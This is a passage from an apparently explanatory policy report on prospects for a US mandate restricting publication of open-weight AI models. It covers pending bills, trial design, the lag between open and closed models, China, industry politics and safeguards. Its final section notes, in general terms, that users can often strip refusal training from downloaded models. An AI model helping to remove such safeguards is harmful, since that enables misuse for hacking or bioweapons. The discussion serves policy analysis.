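| SAFE AI Act draft | Meet federal safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval | Yes |

None of these proposals expressly bans open weights. Several would nevertheless give officials more power over publication than the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill of 2025.

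The newest bills would also leave more room for state mandates. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development, and it defined development to include deciding before deployment whether a model met safety thresholds. Bullock thought courts would probably read this definition broadly. A state ban on unreasonably risky releases, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025, might not have survived. As of December, none of the three leading bills would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. A state legislature could therefore try again even if Congress passed one of them.

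### Stronger evidence of harm

An attack that investigators traced to an open-weight model would do more than anything else to revive a mandate. The clearest evidence would be an indictment or official report that identified the downloaded model and explained why a hosted one would have been less useful to the attackers. The FRONTIER Act might make such evidence more likely to emerge, because it would let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the government in confidence. A hospital could report an attack without waiting for the developer to do so. But criminal misuse of an open model would usually count as a critical safety incident only if it reached the bill's catastrophic level of harm, so officials could easily miss a series of smaller attacks.

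Even a clearly attributed attack might lead to a narrower law. Congress could ban models built for hacking, much as the British Parliament did with models built to make abuse imagery, or it could pay hospitals to improve their security.

Officials might also act on trial evidence before any attack took place. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6 percent of the people without a language model completed the three central tasks. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, to 13.2 percent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group:

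(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 317

That total is about four times the number of participants Hong and colleagues recruited. To measure the risk of publishing weights, the researchers should also give one group an open model without safeguards and another a closed model with them. A large difference between the two groups in a trial of this size would be a sign that the mandates could return.

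A trial might still come too late to affect the release it was meant to inform. Hong and colleagues published six months after finishing their laboratory work, which is about as long as open models take to match closed ones at hacking. Officials might also respond to a trial's results with more testing instead of a mandate. OpenAI's biology warnings in 2025 did not persuade Congress to restrict model weights, although they concerned closed models and relied on less direct evidence than a large trial would provide.

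### A rule that would buy more time

A mandate would be more useful if foreign open models took longer to catch up. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months. If that estimate rose to more than a year and stayed there for several model generations, an American rule would be harder to dismiss as futile, because an American company's decision to publish could then make a dangerous capability public long before anyone else did.

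Hedlin wrote in September, however, that the gap between open and closed models was narrowing. A wider gap might also reduce demand for a mandate, because open models would look less dangerous beside the best closed ones. The case for restriction would be strongest if Chinese open models fell far behind just as an American company prepared to release a frontier model openly. But in 2026 the leading American developers were keeping their best models closed.

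An agreement with China could produce a similar delay without a wider technical gap. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met at the White House in September, and the two governments already had a channel for discussing AI incidents. It would be a more telling sign if the final version of China's export controls required a licence for the first publication of a powerful model, because Chinese officials would then have a legal means of carrying out their side of an agreement.

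China's success with open models is the best reason to doubt that it would agree to restrict them, since Beijing would be limiting one of its companies' main advantages over their American rivals. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI. In response, the institute proposed a safe harbour for open weights, which would legally protect people who meet certain conditions. If Washington adopted this approach, American law would encourage publication instead of restricting it.

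### A split among the companies

A mandate would be more likely to pass if the companies that defended open weights in July 2026 split over the issue. Anthropic's support would not be enough, since it had already refused to sign the industry letter. A clearer sign of a split would be OpenAI or Google publicly supporting a bill that let officials block open release, and lobbying for that provision after other companies objected. Both depend mainly on closed models, so they would lose less from such a rule than Meta or Mistral.

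The reaction to Anthropic suggests why companies that sell access to closed models might not want to support a mandate. Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to prohibit everything that made open models useful. He also noted that OpenAI and Google had signed the letter only after their absence became news. Any such company that supports a mandate will face similar suspicion, even if its safety concerns are sincere.

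Companies might instead accept restrictions they wrote themselves. King & Spalding report that leading AI companies proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Treasury Secretary Bessent had discussed the idea with the industry. If Congress made membership compulsory, the body could set conditions for releasing weights without a new law for each one. But open-weight developers would probably oppose the body if closed-model companies controlled it, because they would have to follow rules written by their competitors.

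### A Democratic Congress

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. The 2026 bills will expire when the current Congress ends, but their sponsors can reintroduce them, and Democratic committee chairs will be able to schedule hearings and votes. A good early sign would be a committee approving a version of the SAFE AI Act or the MONITOR Act that expressly covers the release of weights and lets officials prohibit it. A hearing would be much weaker evidence, since Congress has held many hearings on AI without passing a law.

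Democratic control does not guarantee a majority for such a bill. Some of the party's members helped defeat SB 1047. One of them, Scott Peters, joined the bipartisan group that released the Great American AI Act draft in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He had evidently become willing to support some federal safety rules, but the draft relied on audits and disclosure, which are much less restrictive than a limit on publishing weights.

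A stricter bill would also need 60 votes in the Senate and have to avoid a presidential veto, so Republican support would remain essential. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and Hashim and colleagues called it the only bipartisan bill of the three.

A weaker law could make a later mandate more practical. Bullock argues that the federal government needs to build technical expertise before a crisis, because it cannot do so in a few days or months. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and given it responsibility for outside audits. After a few years of that work, the center would be better prepared to judge whether a model's weights were safe to publish.

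That depends on officials taking the job seriously. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department would run the system, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock still thought it worthwhile to establish the legal powers early, since the Trump administration might become more willing to use them as it received more evidence of serious national security risks.

### Safeguards that survive publication

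A technical advance could weaken the case for a mandate. Hedlin notes that, at present, users can often easily remove an open model's safeguards. Most of these safeguards consist of training the model to refuse requests, which doesn't remove the knowledge it needs to answer them. Developers could try to remove dangerous knowledge more thoroughly, for instance by leaving detailed material on biological weapons out of the training data. An attacker who downloaded the model would then have to supply the missing knowledge as well as train the model not to refuse.

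To show that a dangerous capability had been removed from a model, independent testers would need full access to the weights, expert help and a generous budget. If they repeatedly failed to restore the capability, or could do so only by spending nearly as much as it would take to train a comparable model, officials would have much less reason to stop publication. Officials could approve such a release under a licensing system that required them to judge models after modification, but a flat ban on publishing weights would still prohibit it.

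This approach may work better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out specialised biological information without making the model much less useful to most people. Hacking skills are much harder to remove, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software faults has most of the knowledge it needs to exploit them. Even in biology, an attacker could give the model scientific papers to read, and a capable model might infer much of what its developer had left out.
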